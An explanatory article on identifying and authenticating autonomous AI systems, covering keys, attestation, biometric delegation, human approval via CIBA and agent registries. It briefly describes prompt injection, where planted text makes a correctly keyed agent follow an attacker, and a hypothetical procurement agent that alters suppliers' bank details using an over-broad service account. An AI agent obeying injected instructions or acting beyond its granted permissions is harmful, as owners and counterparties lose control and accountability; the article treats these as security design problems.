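# Continuous authentication of autonomous AI systems without a human user identity

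## What authentication checks, and what an autonomous system lacks

Authentication means checking that a party is the one it says it is. Most people know it as logging in with a username, a password and perhaps a code sent to a phone. Continuous authentication repeats the check while the party stays active, instead of trusting one login for hours. Engineers developed both for people, who can remember a password or scan a fingerprint. Some AI systems now fly parcels, score medical images or place market orders without anyone logging in. A service that deals with such a system still has to know which system it is, and whether it is the same one an hour later.

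### One employee's login

When a payroll clerk logs in to her company's salary system, she first identifies herself by typing her username, which means she claims to be the person listed in a particular company record. She then types her password and taps a security key, and the system authenticates her by checking both against what it has on file for that record. Authorization comes next and determines what she may do. For example, she may correct a colleague's bank details but not change her own salary.

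Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of tools, processes and policies that an organisation uses for all this. *A Survey of Self-Sovereign Identity Ecosystem* (Soltani, Nguyen and An, 2021) defines the identifier, the label that the clerk types first. Let $v(i,u)$ be the value of attribute $i$ for user $u$. The attribute is an identifier within an organisation if $v(i,u)$ exists for every user and $v(i,u_1) \neq v(i,u_2)$ for any two different users. A payroll number meets both conditions, but a job title does not because several employees can share it.

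On the clerk's first day, the personnel office checked her passport, created her account, and registered her password and key to it. Every later login depends on that registration. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a successful login as a demonstration that the claimant possesses and controls the things registered to the account. Concluding that the claimant is the clerk takes a further inference.

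The same guidelines sort the evidence into three factors: something you know (a password), something you have (a device holding a secret key) and something you are (a fingerprint or a face). Multi-factor authentication needs two different factors, so a password plus a PIN counts as only one. A fingerprint is not a secret, and the guidelines accept it only together with a physical device.

After the clerk logs in, the salary system gives her browser a session secret, a long random value. The browser presents it with each request until the session ends, so she does not have to retype her password at every click. The system now checks only the secret, so anyone who copies it, or who sits down at her unlocked laptop, can act as her. A companion volume by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), also titled *Digital Identity Guidelines*, therefore requires sessions to time out and users to authenticate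 again, to confirm that the person "has not walked away without logging out". It favours sessions over presenting credentials continually, because the repetition tires people, though not software, and leads them to invent workarounds.

Between logins, a service can also monitor for signs that someone else has taken over. The companion volume treats "continuous authentication" as another name for this monitoring and makes it optional. The signals include typing cadence, location, and device or browser characteristics. IBM's *Guide to continuous authentication* (Chrystal R. China, 2026) describes a user who usually works during the day on a laptop in Atlanta. If the correct password arrives in the middle of the night from a phone in Mumbai, the system still raises the user's risk score. It prompts for another factor at a moderate score and can end the session at a high one.

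Software that checks typing rhythm scores each sample of typing, and the designer picks a threshold above which a sample passes. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) defines as the point where the rate of accepting impostors equals the rate of rejecting genuine users. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates of 3.77% for a password typed at login and 10.05% for ordinary typing afterwards. When the second check was set to accept 5% of impostors, it rejected about one genuine sample in six.

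Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a stricter test in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*. Their 85 participants typed 40 passwords in weekly sessions over eight weeks, and the researchers tested four matching methods on people left out of the training data. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the stored samples and the new one came from the same week, and from 25.5% to 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. People's typing changes over time, and Dibya and colleagues found statistically significant shifts in two thirds of users over 110 days. At such error rates, typing rhythm can prompt a fresh login but could not replace one.

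### Three systems with nobody at the keyboard

A delivery drone leaves a depot, receives its route from a fleet server over a mobile network and reports its position back. The dispatcher who loaded the drone logged in to the server that morning, but that login is no evidence that the aircraft now reporting its position is the same one.

In a hospital, a chest X-ray classifier scores each new image for signs of disease. A radiographer logs in at the scanner and a radiologist logs in at the reading station. The classifier runs between these two steps, at any hour, fetching the image from an archive and writing back a score. The archive must verify that the program requesting a patient's image is the hospital's own classifier, and the radiologist needs to know that the score came from the version the hospital approved. Stronger login checks for the two employees would not establish either of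 these facts.

In the third example, a trading agent, a person is more closely involved. A trader opens an account with a broker, gives the agent a goal and a budget, and lets it read prices and send orders. The agent may hold an access token, a piece of data the broker accepts as permission for software to act on the trader's behalf. But Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from treating such a token alone as a sign that the person is present, since it can stay valid long after the person has left. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, separates agents that run with no active user from agents that act on behalf of one. The trading agent can be formally acting on the trader's behalf while running with no active user for most of the night.

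*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision towards complex goals. The trading agent fits this description, and so does a drone that chooses its own route around a storm. The classifier has no user either, but it does not fit because it only returns a score for the image it received.

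NIST's login rules do not cover any of these cases. Under NIST's *Glossary*, a "subject" can generally be a device or a piece of software, but in the guidelines the word refers only to natural persons. According to the scope statement by Temoshok and colleagues, the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication, connected devices or programmatic access on someone's behalf.

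Many organisations fill the gap by letting software use a credential that belongs to someone or something else. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites a figure of 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as parties with their own identity. Another 45.6% run agents on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit a human's credentials. In the last case, a broker sees the trader's name on every order, whether the trader or an agent placed it.

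### Keys, signatures and certificates

A machine can hold a secret number and prove that it does, though it has no fingerprint to scan. Nearly every method for authenticating software builds on this ability.

Suppose the drone has a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. The drone can use the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but it is infeasible to produce without the private key. The check fails if a single character of the message changes.

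This already gives a login without a password. The fleet server sends the drone a number it has never used before, the drone signs it with its private key, and the server checks the signature. The private key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper who records the signature cannot reuse it, because the next number will be different.

The server still has to establish whose public key it is using. It can do this with a certificate, a short document stating that a given public key belongs to, say, drone 41, usually with an expiry date. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signature the other parties have agreed to trust, signs the certificate. The server can then recognise a drone it has never connected to before, provided the authority checked the claim properly before signing. The arrangement also assumes that only drone 41 controls the private key, which may not hold, since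 a key stored as an ordinary file can be copied.

A service that has authenticated a party can issue it a token to show on later requests. Tokens are often signed by the issuer and often list what the holder may do. The simplest kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who holds it, as the clerk's session secret does.

The last term is the hash, a short value of fixed length computed from a file of any size. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash or work back from the hash to the file. The hospital can hash the classifier file it approved and compare the result with the hash of the file it is about to run. If someone has altered even one of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the hashes will differ. A hash identifies only a file's content, so copies of the classifier in two hospitals have the same hash.

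### Where AI identity departs from human identity, and from other software

Otsuka and colleagues compare a person with an AI agent on substrate, persistence, verifiability and legal standing. They conclude that identity infrastructure for agents cannot be built by relaxing or extending the infrastructure for humans. Comparing agents with ordinary server software, such as the program behind a bank's website, makes this conclusion easier to judge. Browsers have authenticated such servers by certificate since the 1990s, with no user logged in on the server.

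The server and the agent look alike in what they are made of. A person's identity rests on a living body, but an agent consists of weights, architecture, instructions and credentials, all of which someone can change. A server program consists of code, settings and credentials, which someone can change just as easily.

Persistence also distinguishes an agent from a person, but not from other software. A person stays recognisably the same through sleep and a change of job, while an agent's working context resets repeatedly, even though its model may stay fixed for a long time. Server programs restart too, and large operators start and stop copies all day. Existing systems handle this with workload identity, which treats a running piece of software as a party in its own right. *SoulAuth* (2026), a proposal for identifying long-lived AI systems, points out that one such identity can cover many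 running instances. Legal standing does not distinguish agents from other software either. The law gives a person rights and duties, while any legal standing an agent or a web server has comes from a person or organisation behind it.

An agent's behaviour is harder to verify than a person's fingerprint because it is less stable. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of more than 15,000 people whose fingerprints, given good images, still matched almost as well after up to twelve years. Otsuka and colleagues find nothing comparably stable in an agent's behaviour. The same input can lead to different outputs, partly because many models choose among likely continuations at random and partly because earlier material in the context affects the result. Changing the settings between enrolment and action also alters the behaviour. A web server has no fingerprint either, but its operator can hash the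 program and its settings and, bugs aside, know how it will handle a given request. A hash identifies a trading agent's weights just as exactly, but the operator can predict far less from it about how the agent will act.

This is more true of some AI systems than others. If its weights are unchanged, the X-ray classifier will normally give the same image the same score twice. Like the web server, it behaves differently only after the vendor updates it or someone alters its settings.

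Anyone can copy a server program, but it rarely matters which copy answers, because they all do the same job. Copies of an agent's model, however, can behave differently as soon as they receive different instructions or accumulate different context. By Soltani and colleagues' definition of an identifier, nothing in the weights can identify one copy, because the weights are the same in every copy. Someone has to assign a name from outside to the model, its configuration or the single running instance, and tie that name to a key that is not copied with the model.

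The largest change is that an agent selects its own actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats acting on decisions that a model makes while running as the defining feature of an agent. Companies usually give a program a service account, which belongs to software instead of an employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent is riskier than the usual holder of such an account because it picks actions from inputs that its developer never saw and can delegate to other agents. A backup program's actions are roughly predictable once a server has authenticated it, but a broker can authenticate a trading agent without knowing what it will buy.

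The four-part comparison therefore mostly separates people from software, and only verifiability separates agents from earlier software. This weakens Otsuka and colleagues' case for designing agent identity from first principles. In their own survey of standards, they rate only the workload-identity family as ready for production. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has taken the opposite approach. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing workload and authorization standards to agents and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft as the basis for its own document.

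Otsuka and colleagues object that such methods establish which process is communicating but not what it is about to do. They are right, but the payroll clerk's login cannot show whether she is about to commit fraud either. Her employer relies on her being the same person next week and on a court being able to hold her responsible. The broker can rely on neither with the trading agent, so it needs a dependable link from each order to a person or firm that is responsible for it. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues listed how to bind agent actions to human authorization among their open questions. By November, *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' keys to hardware, reported that NIST's project on agent identity had begun.

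## Which human login factors carry over to machines

A payroll clerk can prove who she is with something she knows, something she has or something she is. Each has some counterpart in a machine, but the counterparts differ widely in how much protection they give.

### Stored secrets and borrowed logins

A program can log in with a password that its operator saves in a settings file. More often, the service issues an API key, a long random string that the program attaches to each request. Both methods take minutes to set up. Unlike a password that a person has memorized, the saved password is in a file that other software on the same computer may be able to read. A correct password or key shows only that the sender has a copy of it.

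NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on public comments about the February 2026 concept paper. It warns that API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity" and that organisations often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million newly leaked credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. *Agent Authenticator* describes one theft in which malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers.

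Some people give an agent their own password instead of an API key, which Fisher and Galluzzo call a common pattern. Nobody can then prove whether the customer or the agent ordered a payment. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. An employer can require this of its own agents using existing standards, but a bank has little control over the agents its customers bring. They expect customers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

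Microsoft has made it harder for software to sign in as a human user. In October 2025 it began to require multi-factor authentication from user accounts that create, change or delete anything in its Azure cloud through command-line tools or programming interfaces. Once the rule applies, a script that signs in as a user with only a stored password fails, and Microsoft tells customers to give such scripts a workload identity instead. Workload identities are exempt from the rule and, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities*, cannot perform multi-factor authentication. The system can ask a person for another factor when a login looks suspicious, but it can only block a workload, for example when a request comes from an unexpected network address or when Microsoft's monitoring rates the identity as risky.

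### Keys held in hardware

The clerk's security key carries over to machines more easily. Many people now log in with a passkey, a key pair that belongs to one website and is often stored in secure hardware on a phone or security key. The browser, not the user, identifies the site requesting the login, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature that the real one would accept. Each login also requires a human gesture, such as a touch, which an autonomous program cannot supply.

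The design in *Agent Authenticator* keeps every part of passkey login except the user's gesture. A separate program holds the keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The runtime, the software that launches the model and manages its connections, takes the service's address from the live connection, as a browser would, so the model can request an action but cannot choose which service the signature is valid for. A passkey signature normally records whether a person was present and whether the device verified that person. The agent's signature instead records whether the action is within the agent's permissions and whether a person approved it.

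The design also grades how well a key is protected:

| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, without hardware isolation |
| 2 | In dedicated secure hardware |
| 3 | In a protected area of the processor that also isolates the agent's code |

A package registry could then demand level 2 from any agent that publishes software, without having to understand every manufacturer's chip. (Level 1 also covers cloud systems that have a workload identity and nothing more.)

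Of the human login factors, possession of a key held in secure hardware carries over best to machines. The hardware prevents an intruder from copying the key but not from using it. Malicious software on the same laptop can still request a signature from the signing program. The program refuses requests from processes it did not launch, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check because it is only software. The author, Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, has not yet built a full version of the design, but the secure chips it relies on are already in use. Even without the rest of the design, these chips prevent an intruder from using the key on another machine.

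### Codes, prompts and a shared host

When the X-ray classifier starts work at three in the morning, nobody is available to enter a one-time code sent to a phone. The hospital could store the code generator's secret on the classifier's server so that the software can produce its own codes. This would satisfy a service that requires a code, but the password and the secret would then be on the same disk, where an attacker could copy both.

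An employee who taps "approve" on a phone prompt authenticates herself, not the classifier. Andrew Bud, who founded the biometrics company iProov, says in Biometric Update's *iProov warns of 'accountability vacuum' with rise of autonomous AI agents* that one-time codes, push prompts and FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, all assume that a human is present. Employees also could not answer prompts for every machine. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems.

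Storing two secrets on one host does not produce two factors, because an intruder who takes over the host gets both. GitGuardian treats this as the basic difference between human and machine authentication. The loss is easy to estimate. Suppose an attacker has a probability $p$ of 1% of obtaining the password by some separate route, and the same probability of obtaining the code generator's secret. If the two thefts are independent, the attacker gets both with probability $p^2$, or 0.01%. Now add a probability $h$ of 0.5% that the attacker takes over the host and finds both secrets there:

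$$P(\text{both}) = h + (1-h)\,p^2 = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051$$

The total is about 0.51%, roughly fifty times the total in the independent case. These figures are illustrative, but whenever $h$ is much larger than $p^2$, the total is roughly $h$, however many secrets the host holds. A third secret would reduce it only to 0.50%.

Adding the second secret still cuts the risk by two thirds, because with only one secret on the host, the attacker's chance would be $h + (1-h)\,p$, or about 1.5%. An independent second factor would have cut a 1% risk a hundredfold. The clerk's factors are not perfectly independent either, since a thief could take a bag that contains both her laptop and her security key, but the thief would still not have her password.

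### A real second factor for a machine

A check counts as a second factor only if it keeps working after an intruder takes over the host, or reveals the takeover. A key held in hardware comes close to meeting this requirement when combined with attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running. Suppose the classifier's server keeps its key in a security chip, and the chip also signs a measurement of the software. Before the image archive accepts a connection, a separate computer compares that measurement with the version the hospital approved. An intruder can't get the key by copying the server's disk, and one who replaces the classifier with another program may be able to use the key, but the measurement will not match.

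The two checks are not fully independent, because both rely on the chip and its manufacturer. In the calculation above, $h$ would become the probability that someone breaks the chip, which should be much lower than the probability that someone breaks into the operating system.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which neither check detects. An attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this requires no change to the underlying model. A trading agent could therefore hold the right key and run the approved software while following an attacker's instructions. The X-ray classifier does not take instructions from its input, so the key and attestation checks together work better for it.

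*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) proposes a security architecture with two more checks for an agent's critical operations. The agent would have to show consistent behaviour, and another authorized agent or a human would have to co-sign. A second agent adds little protection if it runs on the same host or has read the same poisoned web page. A human co-signer is more independent because they share neither the host nor the model.

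Microsoft's check on network addresses is weaker than any of these, but customers can already buy it. It stops a thief who uses a stolen key from somewhere else, but not an intruder working from the host, because the intruder's requests come from the expected address.

### Model weights as a fingerprint

People sometimes look for a machine equivalent of the fingerprint in a model's weights. A biometric is useful for login because it is nearly unique, changes little over the years, is hard to copy, and can be checked by a sensor to confirm that it comes from a live person.

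Weights fail on uniqueness, since every copy of a model has the same ones. They are more stable than a fingerprint between updates, because they do not change at all. But a fingerprint reader accepts a near match, so a small cut does not lock anyone out, while a hash of the weights changes completely after the slightest retraining. The hospital would have to enrol the classifier again after every update, even one that hardly affected its scores.

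Copying is a more serious problem, because anyone with access to the file can duplicate the weights perfectly. Fingerprints are not secret either, but a forger still has to make something that fools a sensor. A remote service has no comparable sensor for weights and only receives a hash over the network. Anyone who has seen the correct hash can send it, so it is not evidence that the model is running at the other end. Weights therefore also fail the test of live presence.

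*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes fixing this by computing an agent's weights from its private key. The Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, would then check the link between key and weights each time the agent's state changes. Agents with different keys would have different weights, which restores uniqueness. An attacker who copied both the key and the weights would still have a perfect duplicate, so security depends on protecting the key, as it does for any other software. It is also unclear how the method would work for a classifier whose weights have to come from training on X-rays.

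A key in a security chip does better on the same four criteria. It is unique to the device, stays the same until someone replaces it, and is very hard to copy. A fresh signature shows that the chip is connected at that moment. A drone has its own chips and radio, and their small manufacturing differences are more like a fingerprint than model weights are.

### Tying an agent to a person

Biometrics can instead identify the human behind the agent. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) argues that anyone can pass on or replay an ordinary token, whereas a face stays attached to its owner. Its system, BIND, mixes a reading of the user's face into the token the agent carries.

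When the user delegates a task, software encrypts the agent's identifier together with the limits of the task. It then adds redundant bits, so that a decoder can later repair errors. Call the result $c$. A camera takes a fresh reading of the user's face, which the software converts into a string of bits $b'$. The token is $s = b' \oplus c$, where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The agent later presents $s$ to an identity provider, which holds the reading $b$ from the day the user enrolled and computes

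$$b \oplus s = c \oplus (b \oplus b')$$

This is $c$ with an error in every position where the two readings differ. Two readings of the same person differ in few positions, so the decoder can correct the errors and recover the agent's identifier and limits. Readings of different people differ in too many positions for the decoder to produce anything usable. On a standard set of face images, the best version recognised 96% of genuine pairs and accepted no false ones. At that rate, one in 25 genuine delegations would fail.

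The provider runs this check when the agent acts, but uses a face reading taken when the user delegated the task. A successful match is therefore evidence that the user approved the task earlier, which suits an agent that works overnight. It does not show that the sender is the agent named in the token, so the agent still needs its own key. Because faces are not secret, the scheme also depends on the camera and its software to check for a live person. An agent that delegates tasks to other agents as it works would have to return to the user for each new token. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest requiring explicit delegation only for critical tasks.

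*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an agent that stores its owner's biometric template in its configuration, compares it with a fresh sample, and works only if the two match. This helps protect the agent from strangers' orders, but it authenticates the owner to the agent, and the owner has to be present. The broker at the other end still has to authenticate the agent.

Several companies sell or demonstrate services that link an agent to its owner. Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users* describes a service that scans the owner's palm and issues each registered agent a signed credential. Other platforms can then check whether a verified human owns the agent, which the company says takes under two seconds. Biometric Update's *Sumsub, Teleport each release tools for managing AI agents at scale* reports that Sumsub, an identity-checking firm, offers a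 comparable product with a test for live presence. Such services can help a broker find the accountable owner, the person or firm that answers for the agent. But an owner can use the same palm to register any number of agents, so the scan cannot distinguish between them.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops the passkey standards, is working on the same link without a biometric database. In April 2026 it announced a working group on authentication for agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026), and it is also developing specifications for payments that agents initiate, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* aims to let users authorize an agent to sign in for them without handing over the raw credentials, and to withdraw that permission later. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's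 *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that this extends passkeys, now in use on billions of accounts, by one step. Writing in September, he still described the main mechanisms as future work, and Fisher and Galluzzo also call FIDO's work early. For now, customers who want an agent to use their accounts may have no standard alternative to sharing a password.

### Asking a person to approve

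The phone prompt failed to authenticate the classifier, but a person can still use it to authorize a particular action. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an existing standard for asking someone who is not at the keyboard. Suppose the trader requires approval for any order above $50,000, and the agent prepares one at two in the morning. The agent sends a request with a short description of the order to the authorization server that issues tokens for the broker. The server forwards the request to the trader's phone, where the trader authenticates and then approves or refuses the order.

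The agent can do other work while it waits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes three ways for it to learn the outcome. It can ask the server at intervals (poll), receive a notice that the decision is ready (ping) or receive the full result (push). An approval produces a token, which GitGuardian recommends limiting to a short time and the one approved action. The log then shows that the agent placed the order and the trader approved it, with the time. In *Agent Authenticator*, the approver's passkey signs a hash of the exact action, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different order.

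CIBA authenticates the trader, and the server has to authenticate the agent separately. Otherwise anyone could send prompts to the trader's phone.

The main objection to human approval is volume. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction from an analyst into hundreds of changes to bids and budgets within seconds. It predicts that a single user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. At ten seconds each, a thousand approvals would take nearly three hours. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA cannot keep up with autonomous agents.

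People who get too many prompts start approving them without reading, which security specialists call consent fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack that already works on human logins, in which someone with a stolen password triggers phone prompts repeatedly until the owner taps "approve". An agent that asks for approval too often has the same effect without an attacker. The record of consent is then no longer good evidence that the user made a decision.

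Prompts can also lead users to share their credentials with agents. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets software ask the user for more information during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that software could ask for a password this way, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information. An extension sends the user to a trusted web page instead, so the password never passes through the agent's software.

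Supporters of human approval reply that it need not cover every step. In *Agent Authenticator*, the person signs a list of permitted actions in advance and marks those that need fresh approval, and the agent carries out the others without asking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes using a policy to allow routine actions automatically, within constraints such as spending limits, and starting a CIBA request only when an action looks risky or unusual. Fisher and Galluzzo mention work by AI companies on "flight plans", approved plans for an agent's actions that reduce the number of prompts.

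This largely answers the objection about volume, but someone has to decide beforehand which steps are dangerous. GitGuardian notes that each of an agent's requests can be permissible while the sequence as a whole is not. With a threshold of $50,000, the trading agent could build a $4 million position from a hundred orders of $40,000 without triggering a prompt. The trader would also need a limit on the total, which the broker can enforce without asking anyone.

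Even when approval prompts are rare, people may not consider them carefully. iProov argues that meaningful approval needs a person with the authority to decide, enough context to make a real choice and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity. CIBA can supply the record and part of the context. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan says user studies are needed to find out whether a trader woken at two in the morning reads the message properly.

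Some decisions cannot wait for an answer. A drone that meets a storm may have only seconds to choose another route, so its operator has to approve the limits before take-off.

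## Deciding what the identity refers to and who answers for it

Anyone who registers an AI system has to decide what its identity refers to before issuing it a key. Similarly, an operator who approves a drone's limits before take-off has to decide whether they apply to that one aircraft, to every aircraft with the same flight software or to the company's whole fleet. The choice matters as soon as somebody swaps a circuit board or installs an update, because her approval may then cover a machine she never considered.

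### What an identifier can name

A hypothetical trading firm licenses one language model and runs it in three configurations. Each configuration combines a prompt (the model's standing instructions), tools and permissions. The research agent reads company filings, the trading agent sends orders to a broker, and the reconciliation agent compares the day's orders with the broker's statement. On a normal day the firm runs 400 instances on 20 servers: 250 for research, 120 for trading and 30 for reconciliation.

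Suppose an order reaches the broker with only the model's identifier. The broker can look up known faults in that model, but the sender could be any of the 400 instances, including the 250 research instances, which should never place orders. It could also be another firm's agent, if the vendor licenses the model to others.

An identifier for the trading configuration narrows the sender to 120 instances. If the broker trusts the firm's records, it can also infer the agent's initial instructions and tools. It still cannot tell which instance sent the order or what that instance has read since it started. If one instance has picked up planted instructions from a web page, the broker has to block all 120 to stop it.

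An instance identifier singles out one running copy of an agent, and investigators can match it to the log of what that copy read and did. It is less useful before anything goes wrong, because an identifier alone gives the broker no reason to trust a process that has just started. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to claims that others can verify, such as a signature over its current code and model. Services would recheck both the identity and the claims at every critical operation.

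*Agent Identity Registry*, a draft that an individual contributor submitted to the IETF, would instead tie each agent's identity to its hardware through a security chip or smart card. OAuth, the usual standard for issuing access tokens to software, authenticates an application but not the particular hardware running it (IETF draft, 2026). Hardware identity suits a drone, which normally runs one flight system. At the trading firm, each server hosts an average of 20 instances, which a device identifier cannot tell apart. An instance that moved to another server mid-task would also change identity.

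Finally, the identifier can name the accountable owner. The broker then knows whom to bill or sue, but it cannot tell a legitimate order from one sent by a research instance that has obtained the wrong key.

The broker needs to identify the owner for liability, the configuration to decide what to allow, and the instance to investigate afterwards. Existing standards do not always separate them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion at a recent IETF meeting about OAuth's client identifiers, which have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one instance of it. Agents that start other agents add to the confusion. If a trading instance launches a helper to fetch prices, the price service may only need to verify that the helper is allowed to read them.

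### After an update, a new prompt or a restart

Some of the trading firm's identifiers should last longer than others. Suppose the firm moves all three configurations to a new version of the model. A month later it rewrites the trading agent's prompt, and a week after that one trading instance crashes and restarts on the same server.

| Identifier | New model version | New trading prompt | One instance restarts |
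|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Changes | Same | Same |
| Configuration version | Changes for all three | Changes for trading only | Same |
| Running instance | All 400 change | The 120 trading instances change | That one changes |
| Device | Same | Same | Same |
| Registered name of the agent | Same | Same | Same |
| Accountable owner | Same | Same | Same |

The registered name, such as "trading agent", stays the same when the model or prompt changes, so the broker can still find the agent's history and permissions. The version numbers show which model and prompt an instance was using when it placed a given order. Without them, the broker would not notice a change that might make the agent trade quite differently.

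Booth and colleagues asked in NIST's concept paper whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The example suggests that some of it should be fixed and some should not. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, similarly wants a persistent identity tied to the organisation, with permissions that the organisation issues for one task and a limited time.

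Model updates are harder to track when an outside vendor hosts the model. The vendor can replace it while the firm's 400 processes keep running, and no identifier changes unless the vendor announces the new version. The firm needs a contract that requires this notice, or a model version that the vendor has agreed not to alter.

When an agent restarts, the new instance sometimes loads the memory that the old one saved, including any malicious instructions in it. A fresh identifier would then make a compromised agent look new, so the log should also record which instance the new one replaced.

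Some changes require more than a new version number. If the firm lets the research agent place orders, the agent should go through registration again, because the people who approved it to read filings never agreed to this new purpose.

### What a registry entry contains

A registry is the organisation's list of the agents it has approved. The trading agent's entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
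|---|---|
| Identifier | trading-agent-02 |
| Owner | Head of the equities desk, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Place share orders within the desk's limits |
| Permitted systems | Broker's order service, market-data feed |
| Version | Model 7.1, configuration 12 |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

ABT Labs would add an accountable executive, a declared operating mode and a risk tier. In response to the concept paper, SpruceID (2026) suggests attaching the identifier to the closed environment an agent runs in, together with its storage, network access and permissions. The firm would then set up identity and access in one step.

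*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show what can go wrong without an entry. A team in a hurry lets a procurement agent use an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approved automatically. No named person is responsible for the agent, and its long-lived credential has allowed all these actions.

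A registry is useful only to auditors unless services check it. If the entry had limited the agent to raising orders, the finance system would have had grounds to refuse the new bank details, but it would have had to check the entry, or a credential derived from it, before accepting the change.

The owner field is the most contested. SpruceID wants every agent's chain of delegation to lead back to a responsible legal person. The IETF draft is also meant for agents that may have no responsible human operator, which SpruceID's rule would exclude. For a broker or a hospital, SpruceID's rule is better, because a security chip can identify the machine that acted, but only a legal person can pay compensation.

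### From registration to retirement

Companies already have a routine for employees who join, change jobs and leave. For agents, the equivalent could run as follows:

1. The future owner requests an entry and accepts responsibility for the agent. A second person approves its purpose and the list of permitted systems.
2. The identity team assigns an identifier that nobody has used before and issues a credential once the software passes its checks.
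3. Developers record each new model or prompt as a new version. A new purpose requires a new approval.
4. The owner confirms at fixed intervals that the agent is still needed and still needs all of its access.
5. At retirement, the team stops the instances, cancels their credentials and removes the agent from every system that admitted it. It keeps the closed entry so that old logs remain readable, and never reuses the identifier.

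Removing access everywhere by hand is easy to get wrong. Booth and colleagues list the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) as an existing standard that could help. It lets one system create, update or delete accounts in others. SCIM does not authenticate or authorize anyone, so it complements the credentials.

An orphaned identity still works, but nobody answers for it. Suppose the head of the equities desk resigns. The personnel office closes her account that afternoon, but the trading agent's key keeps working, and warnings about the agent go to a mailbox nobody reads. Naming a deputy helps, as does a rule that an employee's departure isn't complete until someone else has accepted responsibility for their agents.

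The expiry date limits the damage when these measures fail. If entries lapse every three months unless the owner renews them, an orphaned entry lasts three months at most, and about six weeks on average if departures are spread evenly. This works only if services reject credentials that belong to a lapsed entry.

Frequent renewal is practical for configurations but not for instances. Three entries renewed quarterly require 12 decisions a year. Restarting all 400 of the firm's instances on each of 250 trading days would create 100,000 instance identifiers a year, too many for people to approve. People should therefore approve the configurations, and software should issue the instance identifiers automatically and let them expire when the process stops.

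Employers also know their staff better than their agents. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article that Cisco paid for, quotes Matt Caulfield, who runs Cisco's identity products, contrasting interviews and background checks with the way companies take on software: "We hire agents in minutes." The article lists finding the agents already running as the first capability that companies lack. The point is sound despite Cisco's commercial interest, since a registry cannot contain an agent that nobody reported. Fisher and Galluzzo write in NIST's August blog post that companies struggle to maintain a central registry when employees run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.

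### What the surveys measure

Published figures suggest that few organisations manage agents this way. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which organisations that run agents on shared keys outnumber those that give agents their own identity by about two to one. An Attribit ID article for company boards cites a figure of 23% for organisations that have a formal strategy for managing agent identity. Both sets of figures come from other sources. Such results depend heavily on who answered, because companies that already build agents will differ from employers in general, and a security team may know of fewer agents than the developers do. The figures are therefore better evidence that shared keys are common than of exactly how common they are.

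A shared key also limits what a service can learn. If all 120 trading instances use one key, the broker can identify the group at best. If the research agents use it too, the broker can identify only the firm.

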